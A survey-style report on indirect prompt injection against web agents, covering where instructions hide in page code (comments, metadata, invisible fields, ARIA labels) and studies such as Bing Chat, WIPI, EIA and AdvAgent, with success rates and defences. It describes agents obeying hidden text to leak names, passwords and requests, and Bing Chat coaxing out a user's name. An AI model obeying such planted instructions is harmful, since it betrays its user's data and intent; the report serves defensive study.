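# Malicious instructions hidden in web page code and their effect on web agents

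## How web agents read a page and where instructions can be hidden

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types or answers on a user's behalf. A person might ask one to compare flight prices or fill in a delivery form, and often sees only the agent's answer, not the pages it opened. Many agents receive a page's code, or text that software has extracted from it, sometimes with a screenshot. The code can contain words that never appear on the screen, and if those words read like an instruction, the agent may follow it.

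Indirect prompt injection is the placing of instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them instead of the user's. In structural injection, the instructions are in page code that a human visitor does not see. Visible injection uses text or images that a visitor can see.

### The loop of reading, choosing and acting

The term "web agent" covers several kinds of product. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes systems that navigate sites by clicking, chatbots that search the web before they answer, and small custom tools that watch a page for changes or pull product data out of shop listings. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks through page code, argues that systems that only retrieve text leave out tasks particular to the web, such as booking a ticket on the site itself. A misled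 chatbot gives its user a wrong answer, but an agent that fills in forms can be tricked into sending the user's card number to a stranger.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, surveyed 40 research papers and 68 open-source projects and derived a common four-stage cycle from them. The agent turns the user's request into a goal, reads the current page, decides on the next step, and carries it out in the browser by clicking a button or typing into a field. It then reads the changed page, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The software that passes pages to the model and carries out its actions is called the harness. In 83.8% of the projects, the harness handled the last stage by fixed rules, turning the model's chosen step into a browser command without further checking what the step meant.

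Liao and colleagues put one turn of the cycle into a formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

a = π(i, h, T, A)

Here a is the next action, i the screenshot of the page, h its HTML code, T the user's task and A the list of actions the agent has already taken. The agent's policy, π, is the rule that maps those inputs to an action. Each action (e, o, v) consists of an element on the page, an operation and a value. When the agent fills in an email address, e is the email field, o is typing and v is the address.

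Only T comes from the user. The website supplies i and h, and it also shapes A indirectly, since earlier pages influenced earlier actions. The browser produces the screenshot from the code, so i = φ(h), where φ is rendering, the conversion of code and styling into the page a person sees. Because rendering discards much of what is in the code, a structural injection can change h while leaving φ(h) the same or nearly the same. A visible injection also changes φ(h).

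SeeAct, the agent that Liao and colleagues attacked, makes each decision in two steps. It first looks at the screenshot alone and describes in words what to do next. It then uses the HTML as well to find the matching element. Fully hidden code can therefore mislead SeeAct about where to type, but it cannot directly influence what SeeAct decides to do.

### From HTML to the model's input

Websites describe their pages in HTML. Tags mark headings, links and form fields, and attributes add properties to them, such as a written description of an image. Comments are notes for developers, which the browser skips. Metadata near the top of the file describes the page to other software. Together, these make up the page's markup. The browser turns the markup into a tree of elements (the document object model, or DOM), applies styling rules that set each element's colour, size, position and visibility,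 and draws the result.

The browser builds an accessibility tree from the same elements. This is a simplified outline of the page for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. It lists each element's role, name and state, such as a button named "Search" or a ticked checkbox. Site builders can add names and roles by hand with a set of attributes called ARIA.

The page representation is the form in which a model receives a page. *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's guidance for site builders by Kulikowski and More, lists three: screenshots, raw HTML and the accessibility tree. A screenshot shows the size, colour and closeness of elements, so a large "Delete" button looks like something to treat with care, but images are slow and expensive for a model to process. HTML shows how elements are nested. The accessibility tree leaves out decoration and keeps the function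 of elements. According to the guidance, modern agents combine several of these. Software can also strip out the tags and give the model the remaining words as plain text. Of the projects that Wu and colleagues surveyed, 67.7% could pass the page to the model as some kind of structured text and 39.8% could pass screenshots or rendered layouts, with some doing both.

*TimeWarp* (2026) shows an old Wikipedia home page in three forms. The HTML version opens with a metadata tag and a page title. The accessibility tree starts at the first heading and continues with a list of links, and the screenshot shows the same heading and links. Anything planted in that metadata tag would have reached only a model that read the HTML.

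Developers often choose between HTML and the accessibility tree based on how much text the model must process. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field for a parcel's weight takes up more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the accessibility tree. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) ruled out full HTML for its tests because it used far more tokens, the units in which models process text. Developers who keep HTML tend to trim it, and *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) describes tools that remove scripts and metadata tags because they are less relevant to the task. As a side effect, this trimming removes some of the places where instructions can be hidden.

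Developers of strong agents also have a reason to give them more of a page's code. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that the more capable commercial models completed more tasks with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open models often did worse with HTML.

Two harnesses that both use "the accessibility tree" may also pass on different content. *Region4Web* (2026) starts from a common method, which extracts the tree from Chrome, drops entries with no accessible content and writes the rest as indented text. It then modifies this method by inserting the address from the page code wherever an image or link has no name. The tree would otherwise have left that address out.

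### Why page text can work as an order

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 statement from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. He explains that programmers can fix the underlying cause of SQL injection because a database engine treats commands and data differently. If a program labels the form's contents as data, the engine will never execute them. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token from a single sequence, whether the earlier tokens came from the developer, the user or a stranger's website. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it, so the candidate's data becomes an instruction.

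Developers try to restore the division with role tags, which mark each stretch of text as the user's words, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. A web page arrives as tool output, which the model should use but not obey. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these tags in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the words didn't vary, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

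The researchers then applied the measure to a conversation about gardening. Text in the style of a model's private reasoning scored 85% for "this is my own reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags. The text's style affected the score more than its tags did. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with the degree of this confusion between style and source, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

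The finding applies to both visible and structural injection, because a model can't tell where text in its input appeared on the page unless the representation preserves that information. A model reading HTML could in principle notice the styling attached to a hidden paragraph, but in extracted plain text the same paragraph looks like any other. Khodayari and colleagues found that the representation affects how often models comply.

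### Two kinds of hidden carrier

Some parts of a page are never displayed. These include comments, metadata, and structured data, which consists of machine-readable facts about the page, such as a product's price or an article's author. Response headers, the lines a server sends ahead of the page to tell the browser how to handle it, are also hidden from visitors. They are not HTML, but a harness that passes the server's raw response to the agent includes them.

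Structured data, metadata and comments all have ordinary uses. Khodayari and colleagues note that structured data serves search engines, and that metadata supplies the title and picture that appear when someone shares a link in a messaging app. Comments help developers and their tools. On GitHub, the site where programmers share code, HTML comments don't appear in the displayed text but are in the raw text that a coding agent receives. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments there and found hidden text in 4.9 million of them, or 3.4%, after filtering. It also describes markers that are hidden by design and are not instructions to an agent, so hidden text alone is weak evidence of an attack.

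Instructions can also be hidden in ordinary page elements that styling conceals. A style rule may switch off an element's display, shrink it to a pixel, give its text the colour of the background, push it off the edge of the screen or cover it with something else. Legitimate sites routinely use many of these techniques to hide menus until someone opens them, error messages until an error occurs, and extra screen-reader labels from sighted visitors.

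Researchers identify the two kinds of carrier in different ways. Khodayari and colleagues count everything in comments, metadata, structured data and headers as non-visible because of its location. For page elements, they had to load each page in a real browser, wait 30 seconds for scripts to finish, locate the text and check its size, colour, position and whatever lay on top of it. Their survey found both kinds in use on public sites. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, also split each page into visible and hidden text, but they include image descriptions and invisible characters in the hidden text.

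### How structural and visible injection differ

Which carriers reach the model depends on the representation. The table gives the usual case, and individual harnesses depart from it.

| Where the instruction sits | Extracted plain text | HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | No | Yes | No | No |
| Metadata or structured data | Usually no | Yes, unless trimmed | No | No |
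| Response header | No | Only with the raw response | No | No |
| Element with its display switched off | Yes | Yes | Usually no | No |
| Text in the background colour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Image description or ARIA label | Usually no | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text a visitor can read | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Words inside a picture | No | No | No | Yes |

Nearly all structural injections fail to reach an agent that works only from screenshots, though words inside an image can still mislead it. Visible text gets through whichever way the agent reads the page.

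A visitor, a moderator or a user watching the agent work may notice a visible injection. To find a structural one, somebody has to open the page's source code or run software that does. In practice, this difference in visibility is smaller because an agent's user may never open the page, so even a visible injection can go unseen by any person. By contrast, Chen and colleagues point out that when deceptive pages targeted search engines, a person eventually clicked through and saw the result.

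Hiding an instruction also usually takes more access than posting a visible one. Anyone who can post a review or a comment can place visible text on somebody else's site, but sites commonly strip code out of such posts, so the attacker usually needs control over the page itself to hide anything. Liao and colleagues consider two ways to get that control: a dishonest developer at the site, or an honest one who builds the page with a contaminated software library. *MIRAGE* (2026), which studies attacks through images, calls the need to modify a page's HTML largely impractical under a realistic threat model. That objection is fair when the target is a well-run site belonging to someone else. It is weaker when attackers publish their own pages and wait for agents to arrive, and it doesn't apply to a platform like GitHub, where an ordinary contributor can write an HTML comment into a post.

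A defender can look for signs that text is hidden, whatever the text says. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a browser component that checks how the browser has styled each piece of text and flags any that is in the code but effectively invisible; the prototype concentrates on transparency and font size. A harness can go further and pass on only what is on the screen, as *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) does with a text view that leaves out ARIA attributes, hidden state and page addresses. However, Google's *Accessibility for agents* warns that missing labels can stop an agent from completing a task, and OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers FAQ* advised site owners to add descriptive ARIA labels because the agent in its Atlas browser relied on them. Atlas has since gone out of service, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, but some of the labels that help other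 agents are still invisible to sighted visitors, so they can also hide instructions.

Comparing a page's code with what appears on screen won't expose a visible injection, because the two match. A defender has to judge what the text would make an agent do. Blocking known phrases does little, as David C observes, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. *SnapGuard* (2026), a detector for agents that use screenshots, extracts the text from the image and searches it for wording that would prompt an action, whatever the exact phrase. It first reverses the contrast in near-white areas so that the software can read pale text on a pale background.

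Faint text is hard to classify as visible or hidden. Liao and colleagues made their planted elements fully transparent by default. In a second version, they raised the opacity slightly so that the text showed faintly in the screenshot and could influence SeeAct's first step, though an attentive person might then notice it. Studies also set different thresholds for visibility. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* treats an element as visible from 5% opacity upwards and drops text only when its contrast ratio with the background is below 1.08, where 1 means identical colours. Khodayari and colleagues use a ratio of 4.5, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Much grey text that most sighted people can read falls between those two ratios, so it counts as visible by the first threshold and hidden by the second.

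Image descriptions are a different kind of borderline case, because blind visitors hear them. Text far down a page is also borderline, because nobody sees it without scrolling. Finally, a site can recognise an agent and serve it a different page, where the instruction may be in plain view but no human visitor receives it. This appears to be rare. Chen and colleagues matched text addressed to AI systems on 77 sites, and 76 of them served the same text to ordinary browsers.

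### Counting a success

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, but they define a test case differently. Liao and colleagues count single action steps, such as filling in one field. Khodayari and colleagues gave models a page to summarise and checked whether the reply followed the planted instruction, which tests how the model reads a page but doesn't test a complete agent. The success rate per step can be much lower than the rate for a whole task. If an attack works on 10% of steps and a task contains five exposed steps, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, assuming the steps are independent.

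An attack may also fail because the agent lacks the skill to carry it out. In one comparison in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, attacks on a calendar site succeeded in 9 of 104 runs, or 8.7%. Benign utility, which measures how often the agent completes its ordinary task, was only 12.5%, so some of the attacks may have failed because the agent could not use the site.

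Wu and colleagues correct for this by pairing each attack with a harmless task that needs the same clicks or typing. If the agent fails at both, they record a capability failure and leave the case out:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ (all cases − capability failures)

If an attack succeeds in 20 cases out of 100, and in 30 others the agent cannot complete even the harmless version, the simple success rate is 20%. The corrected rate, which excludes those 30 cases, is 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%. Both rates are correct, but they measure different things and should not be compared directly.

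### A test page about bin collections

A small test from autumn 2026 illustrates most of these points. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Adrian Saxton (2026) describes a fake council page that he published briefly and then showed to the multi-agent system he runs at home. The page listed an annual subscription of £52 for bin collections and £40 for a second bin, with collections on Tuesdays in the north of the district and Thursdays in the south. He planted six instructions to AI systems in it. Five were structural: one each in a comment, an image description, an element with its display switched off, white text on a white background, and a single-pixel element that screen readers skip. The sixth was a note in plain view. Together, the instructions directed the system to send his configuration files to an outside email address, report that the subscription cost nothing, run a command, create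 a new file and a new task, and launch a second agent.

His software extracted only the text between the page's tags, so the comment and the image description never reached a model. The other four, three hidden and one visible, arrived as ordinary text, with nothing to distinguish them from the collection days. Full HTML would have included all six, and a screenshot would have shown only the visible note. An accessibility tree would normally have included the visible note, the white text and the image description.

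Saxton asked about the bins in three ways: from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three responses gave the right prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. He checked afterwards and found no new file, task, email or agent.

Saxton tested his own system on a single page, with instructions he wrote himself, so three correct answers cannot establish a success rate for anyone else's agent. He does not rely on the result either, since the next page will use different words. Once an agent has read a web page, a separate program in his system blocks any tool for writing, sending or running things, though it had nothing to block in this test.

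## 2023 and 2024: the first attacks through hidden page code

### Hidden text for search engines

Site owners were hiding text from people and showing it to machines long before web agents existed. Search engines rank a page partly by its words, so an owner could add popular search terms in white letters on a white background and hope to climb the results without spoiling the page for visitors. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, traces the trick back a quarter of a century. (SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the trade of getting pages to rank higher.)

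Google's spam policies for web search forbid hiding text to manipulate rankings. Their examples include most of the styling tricks that can also hide an instruction, such as setting the opacity to zero. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or not appear in the results at all. The policies also warn site owners that hackers may add hidden text to their pages, which search engines can read but the owners may not notice.

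These rules prohibit hidden text only when it serves solely to manipulate search engines. They exempt sections that unfold on a click, slideshows, tooltips and text for screen readers. Whoever enforces the rules has to judge why text is hidden, because the code can look much the same either way. Researchers faced the same difficulty when they considered how to protect web agents. The possible harm is greater with agents, because a language model might carry out hidden instructions, whereas hidden keywords could change a page's place in search results.

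### Bing Chat and the naming of the attack

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that once a chatbot reads web pages or emails, a stranger can write part of its input and so reach other people's conversations. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to get round the chatbot's rules.

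The researchers' main real-world target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. Users of Microsoft's Edge browser could open it in a sidebar and let it read the page they were viewing. Greshake told Vice that Microsoft had not made clear how the chatbot chose which content to read from which tab. The researchers wrote instructions into HTML comments in files on their own computers, opened the files in Edge and started chatting. Bing Chat followed the instructions, so the sidebar must have given the model more than the page's visible text.

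One of these files contained hidden instructions for Bing Chat to find out the user's real name and pass it on. In the session Greshake and colleagues describe, a researcher played a journalist who asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the journalist's plans for the day, then about their work, and then whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to a supposedly exclusive website, with the name scrambled in the link's address. The instructions included the goal and a request not to arouse suspicion, but the model came up with the topics and methods of persuasion itself.

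Other hidden instructions got Bing Chat to promise a free gift card in return for a login, to present a malicious link as an urgent browser update, to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and to leave The New York Times out of a news summary. The effect usually lasted for the rest of the conversation. Microsoft's filters ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model ignore its rules, but they let similar text through when it came from a page.

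The researchers tested further attacks on mock assistants they had built. In one, a comment in the source of a Wikipedia page about Einstein made the model search for a keyword, and the search returned a longer set of instructions, so the hidden text on the page could be very short. They also tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. Instructions in a comment inside a software package influenced its suggestions in small examples but had much less effect in larger programs.

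Greshake and colleagues report no success rates because, they explain, a live conversation is hard to score. The result depends on what the user asks, whether the chatbot follows the instruction, and how convincing it remains over several replies. They say that many of their instructions worked on the first attempt. Their demonstrations show that the attack was possible against a product in public use, but give no basis for estimating how often it would work. They informed OpenAI and Microsoft, and placed nothing on public pages where other people's chatbots might have read it.

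They also foresaw a problem with using models to filter pages. A capable model may obey the instructions it is screening for. A simpler model that has never learned to follow instructions is safer in that respect, but it may miss a disguised instruction, such as an encoded one.

### WIPI: success rates on copied pages

A year later, Wu, Wu and colleagues measured how often hidden text worked on chatbots that fetch web pages (*WIPI*, 2024). They tested ChatGPT with seven web-reading plugins (add-ons from outside developers) and eight custom versions of ChatGPT made for browsing. They also built their own agent to test three open models, because the open-source agents they tried either didn't work or ran only on stored pages. All these systems read pages and answered questions about them, and none had to fill in a form.

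The researchers copied four real pages, one each from The New York Times, Reddit, a personal blog and Google's search results. They added one of ten instructions to each copy, in letters too small to see, and put the copy online. Five of the instructions asked for a harmless change of role, such as acting as a translator. The other five simulated attacks by asking the chatbot to summarise the user's chat history, open another site, recommend a risky link, display a picture or give false information. The researchers tested every combination of page and instruction five times by giving the chatbot the page's address.

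ChatGPT with plugins followed the hidden instruction in 93.86% of 1,400 attempts, and custom versions of ChatGPT did so in 90.94% of 1,600. The open models always followed it. With plugins, the instruction to open another site worked least often, at 62.86%. In a further test, the user asked for a summary of the page instead of only pasting in its address. ChatGPT still followed the hidden instruction over the user's request in 85.5% to 93% of attempts, depending on the plugin.

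These rates depended heavily on the wording around each instruction. Wu and colleagues wrapped every instruction in a template of emphatic, repeated sentences meant to override the user's request. On the plugin Web Pilot, attacks succeeded 97% of the time with the template and only 35.5% without it. The template made the most difference for the five stand-ins for attacks. Without it, they worked in only 10% of attempts on average, compared with 61% for the five role changes, so a plain hidden request for something harmful was already a weak attack in early 2024.

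Part of the template claimed that the user had already agreed. ChatGPT sometimes asked for confirmation before acting on a page's instructions, and it accepted this claim as the user's reply. When the researchers removed these claims, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 67%. This was an early sign of the confusion between sources that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell later measured inside models.

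The hidden text also had to reach the model, and the Web Pilot plugin cut long pages short. In a preliminary test on the blog page, the model received none of the instructions placed in the middle or at the end in 50 attempts. The truncation protected the user from these instructions, although it was not a security measure.

The method of hiding the text made little difference. Wu and colleagues tried tiny letters, letters in the background colour, fully transparent letters and letters positioned off the screen, and success rates ranged from 93% to 97%. With 200 attempts per method, those differences are too small to rank the methods. The plugins read the page's source code, so the styling didn't hide the text from them. The researchers didn't test the same words in plain view, so their results don't show whether hiding an instruction makes it less likely to work.

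Security scanners did not detect the hidden instructions. VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from 91 security vendors, gave the same results for pages with and without them. One vendor flagged the copied Reddit page in both versions, perhaps because the content didn't belong at that address. A second scanner, IPQS, passed every page. Such tools mostly look for malicious code, and the attack only added sentences to the pages.

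### EIA: a false field in a real form

Liao and colleagues studied agents that act on web pages instead of chatbots that read them. They considered attacks like WIPI too easy to notice, since a user who asks for a summary and gets something else will suspect the page. In their environmental injection attack (EIA), the agent leaks the user's data during a task and then finishes the task as normal. They published the work in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

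The attacker in the paper's threat model is either a dishonest developer at the site or the author of a contaminated code library. To show that the second route is realistic, the paper cites XZ, a widely used Linux library in which a backdoor went unnoticed for some time before it was discovered in 2024. The case shows how far contaminated code can spread, but not how often it reaches websites, because XZ is not a web library. The attacker knows what the site is for, such as selling tickets or gift cards, but not what the user has asked for or what the agent has done so far.

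The attacker may want a single personal detail, such as an email address, or the user's whole request. A request to book a flight reveals the route, the date and the traveller's contact details. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that stealing a single detail doesn't require an AI system, because a developer who controls a page can add a conventional malicious script that copies whatever anyone types into the real fields. Such a script can't copy the whole request, because the user gives it to the agent and nobody types it into the site. Theft of the whole request is therefore the new danger, though it turned out to be much harder than stealing a single detail.

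The test used tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites with saved copies of the pages. The researchers chose 177 steps at which an agent had to enter personal information, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to find candidates and then checking each by hand. They inserted an invisible field into each saved page, with a short, ordinary-looking note saying that this was the right place for the information. A script would send whatever the agent typed there to the attacker and then remove the field. An attack counted as successful if SeeAct, the agent under test, chose the false field and typed the correct information into it.

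They compared three versions of the false field: a new form with the note in its text, the same form with the note in an ARIA label (an attribute), and a copy of the site's real field with the note in an attribute. They put each version in eight positions, from the top of the page to the bottom. The table gives the average success rate across these positions, with the best position in brackets.

| Model in SeeAct | Steps completed without attack | New form, note in text | New form, note in attribute | Copied field, note in attribute |
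|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 78% | 45% (67%) | 44% (58%) | 38% (70%) |
| LLaVA-1.6 Qwen 72B | 55% | 35% (49%) | 22% (41%) | 18% (43%) |
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B | 10% | 11% (16%) | 6% (8%) | 5% (9%) |

The highest success rate, 70%, came from GPT-4V with a copied field directly above the real one. Moving the copied field directly below the real one cut the rate to 25%. Averaged over all models and versions, the success rate was 39% for fields directly above the real one, 23% for those directly below it and 6% for those at the very bottom of the page. The researchers think the model tends to pick the first suitable field it comes to.

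Position mattered less for notes in the text. On GPT-4V, they worked 67% of the time just above the real field and 66% just below it. On average, they also worked better than notes in attributes, by a clear margin with the two open models but only barely with GPT-4V. However, the most successful single version used an attribute, so a harness that removed invisible text but kept all ARIA labels would still have let it through.

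Liao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. The attack succeeded in up to 70% of steps with GPT-4V, which completed 78% of steps without an attack. For the larger LLaVA model, the figures were 49% and 55%. The attack success rate was about 90% of the normal completion rate for both models, which suggests that much of the difference between them comes from how well each fills in any field. The small LLaVA model completed so few steps that its low attack rates are weak evidence of resistance. Three models are too few to distinguish general skill from susceptibility to the attack.

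### Why the whole request stayed out of reach

When the researchers changed the note to an instruction to enter the user's whole request, SeeAct did not type the request into the invisible field in any of the 177 steps, with any model or in any position. This is because SeeAct works in two stages. It first plans from a screenshot, where the invisible note did not appear, so the plan was a normal one, such as typing the recipient's name. In the second stage, when SeeAct had the HTML, it often chose the false field but typed only the name, as planned.

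Liao and colleagues then tried the faintly visible version of the note. With GPT-4V, the success rate rose from zero to as much as 16%, depending on the note's position. It stayed at zero with both LLaVA models, which the researchers attributed to their weaker ability to read text in images and follow it. The attacker therefore had to give up full invisibility to steal the one thing that a conventional script could not.

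SeeAct's designers gave the planning step only a screenshot to help the agent complete tasks, and this also happened to provide protection. It is an early example of the harness determining what an attack could achieve. Researchers studied this subject again with SeeAct in late 2026.

### Scanners, warnings and the case against deleting invisible elements

VirusTotal flagged none of the EIA pages, even though they contained a script as well as the misleading notes. The user would also have had little chance of noticing a successful theft, because SeeAct nearly always carried on correctly with the next step of the task.

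A person watching the screen might have noticed something odd, because an invisible element still takes up space, and the researchers' automatic insertion sometimes left an unexplained white gap in the form. They therefore prepared five pages on which the false field left almost no trace, adjusting one by hand, and the attack succeeded against SeeAct on four of them. Liao and colleagues recommend that agents ask for permission before entering personal information, but they point out that a user who is driving while an agent books a flight can't check each field.

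The researchers also tried three different additions to SeeAct's standing instructions, telling it to beware of prompt injection, to avoid elements that websites don't normally have, and to rely on what the screenshot showed. The attack's success rates hardly changed. Following the last instruction would have defeated the attack, since the false field was not in the screenshot. The researchers suggest that the warnings failed because the notes read like ordinary guidance and the model cannot reliably tell what belongs on a normal page. A filter for suspicious keywords would also miss the notes, because a note about where to type a name contains none.

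Liao and colleagues object to deleting every invisible element before the agent reads the page as a defense, because many legitimate elements start out fully transparent and become visible later, during an animation or when the user does something. Deleting them all could break the page or remove a button the agent needs. Google's exemptions for tooltips and folded sections also allow for legitimate content that starts out hidden.

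The objection is strong against removing elements from the page itself, but weaker against a harness that leaves the page intact and withholds each element from the model until it appears on screen. The model would then receive a menu when the menu opened, and would never receive a field that stayed invisible. Some later harnesses and defences work roughly this way. This approach does not address the screen-reader labels that some agents rely on.

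The researchers raise a similar concern about training models to ignore all instructions in web pages. Pages contain many useful instructions, such as a note on how to enter a date, and an agent that ignored them would fill in forms badly. A model needs a way to distinguish instructions about the user's task from instructions that serve someone else. EIA's note was hard to classify because it appeared to be about the user's task.

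### AdvAgent: hidden text that a model learned to write

The attacks described so far used text written by hand. For *AdvAgent*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), who included several of the EIA researchers, trained a model to write the text. They first had GPT-4 generate candidate texts and tested them on SeeAct. They then trained a smaller model on the successful texts, and afterwards on comparisons between successful and failed ones.

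The attack aimed to change a single value in an action the agent was already going to take. In one example, the user asked SeeAct to add Microsoft shares to a portfolio, and it added NVIDIA shares instead. In another, the user wanted to know the side effects of Tylenol, and SeeAct searched for those of aspirin. The malicious text was in an attribute of the field the agent was about to use, so it did not change how the page looked.

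Xu and colleagues chose 440 Mind2Web tasks from finance, medicine, housing and cooking, with 240 for training and 200 for testing. An attack succeeded only if SeeAct picked the right field and operation and entered exactly the value the attacker wanted. This happened in 97.5% of cases with GPT-4V and 99.8% with Gemini 1.5. They also adapted three existing methods for comparison. The best of these used texts GPT-4 had written without feedback from the agent, and it succeeded in 64.3% and 28.0% of cases, respectively. When the smaller model learned from successful texts alone, it reached 69.5% on GPT-4V. Tiny changes could decide the outcome, and in one pair of examples a different pronoun turned a failure into a success.

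This result is hard to reconcile with the explanation for EIA's failure to obtain the whole request. SeeAct again planned from a screenshot that showed nothing unusual, but hidden text changed what it typed. This is probably because SeeAct's second step, which reads the HTML, also writes the final value. EIA's handwritten note could not make that step depart from the plan, but text that a model had tuned against SeeAct's responses could make it swap one company's name for another. Planning from the screenshot therefore offered less protection than EIA's zero success rate for the whole request suggested. Replacing one short value is also a smaller departure from the plan than typing an entire request, which Xu and colleagues did not attempt.

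The researchers tested three prompt-based defences on Gemini 1.5. One enclosed the user's request between random strings of characters to set it apart, one warned the agent about injection, and one repeated the request in similar words so that the agent would keep to it. The attack still succeeded in an average of 89.8%, 88.8% and 89.8% of cases respectively. In finance, success fell from 99.2% to between 57.2% and 65.6%, while in housing and cooking it stayed at 100% with every defence. The researchers don't explain why finance was different.

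These high success rates fell when the text was used on another model or moved elsewhere on the page. The researchers tried 100 texts that had worked on GPT-4V, 25 from each domain, on Gemini 1.5, and only 18% succeeded. Most of those were in medicine, where the rate was 60%, and none were in finance. Moving the text before the target field reduced success on GPT-4V to 71% on average and to 26% in finance. Success barely changed when the text was put in a different attribute of the same field (97%) or used a new false value (98.5%).

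An attacker would thus need to practice many times beforehand against the same model in the same agent to reach rates like those in the main test. This is feasible when the agent is a public product that anyone can run, but harder when the company behind it changes the model or the page format without notice. The 97.5% rate is best read as what a well-prepared attacker could achieve against an unchanging target.

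### Saved pages, a single agent and control of the site

EIA and AdvAgent both tested single steps on saved pages from Mind2Web, so their success rates may differ from those on live sites. EIA also supplied the correct earlier steps of each task, so SeeAct always reached the dangerous field without having made a mistake. Agents of that period often failed long before such a point, which would have lowered the attack's success rate on a live site, although a full task can also contain several exposed steps, which would have raised it. Both papers list the lack of live, end-to-end tests as a limitation.

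Both papers also attacked only SeeAct. Its two-step design affected the results throughout, and an agent that reads an accessibility tree or works only from screenshots would have posed a different problem for the attacker. The models tested, GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, have long been superseded, and developers have since trained newer ones specifically to resist injection. Liao and colleagues wrote that web agents were not yet ready for real use and that the attack posed no immediate threat. The percentages describe the systems of 2023 and 2024 and can't be used as estimates for current products.

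The assumption that the attacker controls the page's code matters as much as the age of the models. A dishonest developer at a brokerage could change a customer's order on the company's server without tricking an agent into typing the wrong name. Hidden text makes more sense for an outsider who has no access to the server but whose contaminated library runs in the page. Even this outsider could often rewrite the form with an ordinary script, though security tools are more likely to catch that than a misleading sentence in a label.

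Under the threat model behind Bing Chat and WIPI, the attacker has less to do and only needs to publish a page and wait for a chatbot to read it. Wu and colleagues tested this once, on a small scale. They put a made-up word and a hidden instruction on their own page, then asked ChatGPT to search for the word without giving it the address. ChatGPT found the page and followed the instruction. No other page on the web competed for that word, so the test shows that an attack through search was possible but not how often an ordinary search would have led ChatGPT to the page.

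## 2025: accessibility trees, page summaries and pages shown only to agents

SeeAct, the agent that researchers attacked in 2024, read raw HTML. Many other agents read the accessibility tree, which leaves out much of the code where an attacker can hide text. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) showed in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* that planted text could also control such an agent.

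### Strings that work for many requests

The agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. In its harness, BrowserGym, the model chooses each step from a list of permitted commands, such as a click on a numbered element. The planted text was a string of characters, found by a computer search and meaningless to a person, that made the model reply with one command of the attacker's choice.

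Johnson and colleagues call some of these strings universal, meaning that they keep working when some conditions change. One test varied the user's request but kept the site and the attacker's command the same. Another varied the site but kept the attacker's aim the same. No string worked across all sites, requests and models.

The test with varying requests used five real sites, with one command for each. On a site selling brewery tours, the string made the agent click a banner advertisement. On the page of Norway's mission to the United Nations, it made the agent follow a link to the mission's Twitter account. Other commands would be more useful to a site's owner than to a criminal. On chess.com, the agent reported that its task was impossible because cheating was not allowed. On Google Translate, it closed the tab, which could help a busy service turn away automated visitors.

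The researchers tried each string on 200 different requests. The agent gave the attacker's command at least 83% of the time on every site, with the lowest rate on the brewery site. These rates are for single replies, so they don't show how a longer task would have ended. They also apply only if the string reaches the model. The paper suggests hiding the string in transparent text, in a link's address or in an element concealed by styling, but it doesn't compare these methods. An accessibility tree usually leaves out an element whose display is switched off, so a string hidden that way might never reach the model.

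The model was more likely to ignore the strings and do as the user asked when the request had one obvious action, such as clicking the logo to return to the homepage. In other failed attacks, the model began by reasoning about the goal, as BrowserGym's prompt suggested, and never produced the attacker's command. Strings of this kind may be less reliable against the many newer models that reason at length before they act, but the researchers tested no such model.

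In the test with varying sites, the string was meant to make the agent send the user's name and password to an outsider. The researchers copied real login pages and added a pop-up box to each, to simulate a malicious browser extension that inserts the string into every login page its user visits. They prepared the string on eight pages, and it worked on seven of them. They then tried it on eleven other pages, where the agent leaked both the name and the password on three and at least one of the two on six. With only eleven pages, three successes are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 6% and 61%.

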